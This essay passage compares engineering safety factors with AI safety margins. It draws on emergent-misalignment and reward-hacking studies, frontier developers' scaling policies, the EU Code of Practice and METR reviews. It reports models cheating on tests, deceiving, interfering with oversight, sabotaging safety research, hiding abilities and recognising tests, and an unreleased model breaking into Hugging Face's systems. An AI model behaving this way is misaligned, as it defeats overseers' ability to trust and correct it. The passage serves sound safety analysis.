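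Spare weights do not protect against bad answers, though. If a model has learned that a poisonous mushroom is edible, it will probably still give that answer after losing a third of its weights, and adding more weights would not correct the error.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a classifier has learned from mushrooms with caps between 2 and 8 centimetres wide, in a region where those below 5 centimetres happened to be poisonous and those above it edible. Its boundary is at 5 centimetres, so no mushroom in the training data was more than 3 centimetres from it. A new mushroom with a 30-centimetre cap is 25 centimetres from the boundary, more than eight times as far as any training example. If that distance is used as the safety margin, this mushroom is the one most safely classified as edible, even though the training data contain no evidence about mushrooms of that size.

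Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) explain in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that distance from the boundary is a reasonable guide only where there are plenty of training examples. Elsewhere, they call the distance "fairly meaningless" because the boundary comes from the model's built-in assumptions. A certified radius has the same limitation. It can prove that the answer for the 30-centimetre mushroom is stable even when that answer is wrong.

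Some classifiers give no answer when an input is close to the boundary and pass it to a person instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this rule would miss the giant mushroom, and recommend that a person examine every input with a rare combination of features, however high the model's confidence. This is sensible for medical scans, but a car that has to brake within milliseconds cannot wait for a person to examine the input.

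### Training towards the wrong goal

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs, and the score may reward something they did not intend. For instance, a model scored on passing software tests may learn to cheat on them. A larger model is not naturally protected against this and may be better at cheating. The Mars Polar Lander's incomplete requirements were a similar problem.

A wrong score can also affect behaviour well beyond the task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for inaccurate answers in subjects such as law and car maintenance, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly harmful, but they deceived more often and interfered with oversight. In an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from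 Reward Hacking*, models that learned similar cheating went on to sabotage safety research.

### Whether small training changes have small effects

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with several kinds of bad advice. In one case they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not behave like this.

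They also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code the bad share had to reach three-quarters. A developer who expected at most 5 per cent of the health data to be wrong might read this as a factor of safety of 5.

The threshold for code was three times the threshold for health advice, so a developer could not assume either figure for a new subject. Wang and colleagues also caution that attackers have used much smaller shares of bad data to influence models.

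Diluting bad training data does not always weaken its effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of bad ones can strengthen the bad examples' effect. In a harmless demonstration, the bad examples alone never produced the unwanted habit, but after the researchers added enough clean data, it appeared in 72 per cent of the relevant replies. Developers therefore cannot assume, as toxicologists do about poisons, that dilution never increases the harm.

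However, a model may show some warning signs before its answers go wrong. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity, which they call a toxic persona, that is also active when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. When 5 per cent of the data was bad, this pattern was already noticeably stronger, although the model's answers still seemed normal. An overloaded beam gives a similar warning when it sags, but someone inspecting a model has to know which of about two million patterns to watch.

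Small changes to the right internal pattern do have small effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers strengthened similar activity in an untouched model in steps, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. A random disturbance of the same size had no effect. The behaviour was therefore continuous, but its strength depended on the direction of the change as well as its size, as with the 10,000 inputs.

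It is less clear why training on one subject changes a model's behaviour so generally. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit the bad examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises supporting work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a generally misaligned model fitted the examples better and was more stable than one misaligned only on the narrow task. The effect is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

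Some of the reported suddenness may come from how researchers measure it. They often ask another model to score each answer from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. A gradual slide from 40 to 25 would then look like a jump. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure their model. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Wang and colleagues had reversed emergent misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, a result worth checking with the same control.

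Low rates of misalignment are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that training a model on harmless matters of taste still produced misaligned answers about 5 per cent of the time, roughly the rate another study found after training on bad code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or the test counts some merely odd answers as misaligned. This uncertainty casts little doubt on rates as high as 45 per cent.

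Emergent misalignment is consistent with the idea that a network responds continuously. But a developer cannot tell from the narrowness of a training set how widely its effects will spread, and testing the model's answers may not help. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that such tests cannot certify how a model will behave after even one small further update. They demonstrate this with purpose-built models and do not claim that such cases are common.

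### Safety reserves in machine learning

Kush Varshney, then at IBM, first proposed carrying engineering safety principles into machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). In their later paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh give a formula for a safety reserve. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions in which people will use the model, such as the mix of patients at a hospital. R(h, θ) is the average harm that model h causes under those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the harm from the best model the developers could have built if they had known θ. They should then choose the model that minimises one of these:

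factor: the largest value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ) over all θ

margin: the largest value of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) over all θ

Suppose a hospital's patients may turn out to be mostly young or mostly old. The table gives harmful errors per 1,000 patients for three models.

| | Mostly young | Mostly old | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible model | 2 | 10 | | |
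| Model A | 2 | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Model B | 4 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 12 | 2.5 | 3 |

If the training data came mostly from young patients, ordinary training would favour A. The factor favours B and the margin favours C. Both B and C do slightly worse than A under the expected conditions and much better if the developers are wrong about the patients. Spare steel has roughly the same effect. The developers also do not need to know how likely each mix of patients is.

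Unlike a beam's safety factor, a factor of 2 here means that the model may do twice as much harm as necessary. Even a perfect factor of 1 would not make the model safe if the best possible model were dangerous. The developers must also list the possible conditions in advance, whereas the floor beam held a printing press that nobody had listed. If the hospital begins to treat children, and the developers did not list them, the table does not cover them.

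Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest limiting how much more harm a model may do to a protected group than to everyone else, for instance to a ratio of 5 to 4. This may be a good rule, but it only compares two groups and doesn't provide a safety margin. A model that harms 10 people in 1,000 in the protected group and 8 in 1,000 elsewhere satisfies it, and so does one that harms 100 and 80.

The proposal is most useful when developers can name the ways the world may differ from their data and can measure harm correctly. If the hospital counts a missed tumour as no worse than an unnecessary second scan, every number in the table is wrong, and choosing the model with the smallest ratio will not correct the error.

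## Safety margins in the rules for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable AI models must consider safety margins if they follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

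A developer that signs must list the large-scale risks its model could pose, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and normally has to define tiers for each one. The tiers depend mainly on what the model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.1, the developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

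- The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers did not bring out everything the model could do.
- The safeguards may fail, because somebody gets round them or switches them off.

All three would be familiar to a structural engineer, since they correspond roughly to the unexpectedly heavy loads, imperfect theory and poor material in Hansson's list of what a safety factor covers.

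The Code gives no size or unit for the margin. It requires only the risk tiers to be measurable, although the law firm Gilbert + Tobin says developers must "quantify the safety margin". Developers may estimate the risk itself in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and the gap between two such ratings can't be calculated.

Some of the surrounding provisions are more concrete. A developer must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, and it must act if a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon. It must also give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The Ariane 5 inquiry similarly recommended declaring the limits of every critical device.

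The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine the providers of these models. The Commission has apparently not yet published guidance on how large a margin should be or penalised anyone for leaving too small a margin, so developers currently decide the size themselves.

### The buffer that had a number

Anthropic once had a safety margin that an engineer could have checked. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured progress in effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic aimed to design warning tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It would repeat the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold.

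Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute and the warning tests are set to trip at 1. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at just under 1 unit and sees no warning. The next test comes at just under 4 units, where the model trips the warning but is still below 6. This leaves a safety factor of 6 divided by 4, or about 1.5, for Anthropic to finish the tests and stop training.

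This margin works only if capability rises steadily with effective compute and the developer knows how a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount would behave. It also doesn't account for improvements that need little or no training. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the prompting methods, tools and similar enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A fivefold gain would make a model at 1.5 units perform like one at 7.5. Anthropic partly allowed for such improvements by also retesting every three months.

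The numbers did not last. The table shows how the three best-known developers have changed their arrangements.

| Policy | How far below the danger level the warning comes | When the developer tests again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | a factor of 6 in effective compute | after a fourfold increase, or three months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | no fixed number | after a fourfold increase, or six months |
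| Anthropic, 2026 | an early-warning threshold for automated research | for periodic risk reports |
| OpenAI, 2023 | no fixed number | after a twofold increase |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no fixed number | mainly before releases |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | an "adequate" buffer | after a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | an alert threshold for each danger level | "regularly" |

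By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had replaced the sixfold buffer with a preliminary assessment, a fuller one if the model had improved enough, and an informal forecast of how far it might improve before the next round of assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the policy around risk reports and outside review. Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models could pass the readily available biology tests, but the results were not strong enough evidence to persuade the public that the risk was high.

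Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. The gap between the two levels gives some warning. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

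### Load and strength

In these policies, the closest equivalent to a load is the model's ability to do harm, and the equivalent of strength is the greatest such ability that the developer's safeguards can contain. Developers can test the model's ability, with difficulty, but they mostly have to rely on judgment to decide what the safeguards can contain. Effective compute at least put the model and the danger level on the same scale, which was probably the main merit of the 2023 buffer.

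OpenAI's High threshold for biology is an example of a missing scale. It concerns whether a model enables novices to create biological or chemical weapons. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the developers' safety work, criticizes this wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* because it could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. The two readings differ by a factor of 10,000, far more than any plausible margin.

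The other conditions behind a factor of safety hold only partly for advanced AI. Safeguards that can contain a capable model will usually contain a weaker one. Adding safeguards presumably strengthens the containment, but no developer can claim that doubling its monitoring makes it safe to run a model twice as capable. Copies of a model do not vary as beams do, so a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably defeat them on the rest.

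A developer gets warning only if dangerous abilities appear gradually and show up in tests. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include three reasons to doubt that they will: models might be hiding abilities, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### A model below the threshold

A precise test score can still be far too low. Suppose a developer has decided that a model is dangerous if it can break into 60 of 100 practice computers. The model being tested gets one attempt at each and breaks into 42. The factor of safety is 60 divided by 42, or about 1.4.

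Suppose the model always gets into 30 of the computers, never gets into another 30, and has a 30 per cent chance of getting into each of the remaining 40 on each attempt. Its expected score is 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 42, the score the developer measured. If the developer repeats the test, the score will usually stay within about 3 points of 42, so the margin of 18 looks comfortable.

An attacker can give the model a simple tool that starts it again after each failure. With k attempts, it is expected to get into

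30 + 40 × (1 − 0.7^k)

computers. The attacker may also find a better prompt, which raises the chance of success on each attempt from 30 to 50 per cent.

| Attempts at each computer | Computers entered, original prompt | Computers entered, better prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 56 | 65 |
| 4 | 60 | 68 |
| 10 | 69 | 70 |

Four attempts are enough to reach the danger level with the original prompt, and two with the better one. The model's weights have not changed since the developer tested it. Running the original test more often would never have exposed the problem, because the developer measured the wrong thing.

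The developer can correct for this weakness by allowing as many attempts as an attacker could afford and hiring people to look for better prompts. A margin of 10 points on that harder test would be stronger evidence of safety than 18 points on the easy one. But the margin would still have to cover any tools invented after the test, including those that let the model break into the 30 computers it never entered.

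### When the error is larger than the margin

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test.

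If a developer had set a danger level of 40 hours, the factor of safety would have been 2.8 at the best estimate, 6.7 at the lower end of the interval, and 0.4 at the upper end. A factor of 0.4 means that the model would already have been well past the danger level. A factor of 2.8 is therefore too small for a measurement this uncertain.

Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but they are slow and expensive to make, and models keep improving in the meantime. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

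Experience with released models provides only limited evidence that they are safe. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. By the formula for failure-free testing, five weeks without a major incident support only the claim that such incidents happen less often than once every 12 days. METR also had other evidence, including its own tests.

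### Safe because it is not capable enough

In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Three METR researchers reviewed this argument and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

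They judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

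Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability is a safety margin that protects against more kinds of mistakes than anything else in the developers' plans. A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that requires one, whether its goals are wrong because of bad training data, a faulty score or something nobody has thought of. Similarly, the floor beam's spare steel held up the printing press even though nobody had predicted that load.

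But developers are working as hard as they can to make models more capable, which uses up this margin. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, a factor of safety of 4 lasts eight months. The owner of a building may put a heavier machine on the floor, but is not trying to double the load every four months.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that the margin has been shrinking. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) already attributed part of the low risk to Claude Opus 4's limited abilities. The clearest comparison concerns a different risk, that models might take over research and development. METR (May 2026) accepted that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because other evidence indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included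 a small staff survey with one missing answer counted as a "no".

By November, the assessment of newer models was less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, so readers can't directly compare the distance to the threshold across the two reports.

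A model can cross a warning line while the overall risk is still low, because the line is supposed to come before the danger. But as models become more capable, any argument that the risk is low will have to depend more on good training and monitoring, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence weakest.

### Whether to require a margin anyway

Without a margin, a developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold can treat the doubt as permission to continue. With one, the doubt counts against the model. There are signs that this changes what companies do, even when the margin has no number:

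- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. It had not established that the model had.
- Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards that spring, after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the danger level itself.
- In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

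All three companies acted before they were sure, as an engineer does when adding extra steel. But these are the companies' own accounts, and nobody knows how often a developer has looked at a similar result and decided that the margin was wide enough.

The main objection is that the word "margin" suggests a reliability that has not been established for advanced AI. A regulator who reads that a bridge has a safety margin of 100 per cent knows what the engineer measured and roughly how such bridges behave. The regulator knows much less when a developer reports an "appropriate" margin below a threshold it wrote itself, on tests it chose. The Ariane engineers also believed they had a large margin, so they left out a check.

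A safety margin also needs consequences for using it up. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments, in the third version of its policy, to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may be right that a fixed rule written years in advance will fit badly. Still, a company can move its threshold, whereas a beam that uses up its margin breaks regardless of what its owner thinks. The Code is firmer because a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, but the signatory makes that judgement itself.

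On balance, the requirement seems worth keeping if regulators ask for more than a statement that a margin exists. A developer could report its margin in the units of a particular test, along with the measurement error in the same units, the effort its testers put into prompts and tools, and an estimate of how soon the next model will use up the margin. For the model with 42 break-ins, the developer would disclose that the score came from a single attempt at each computer. An AI Office official could then ask how the model does on a fourth attempt.
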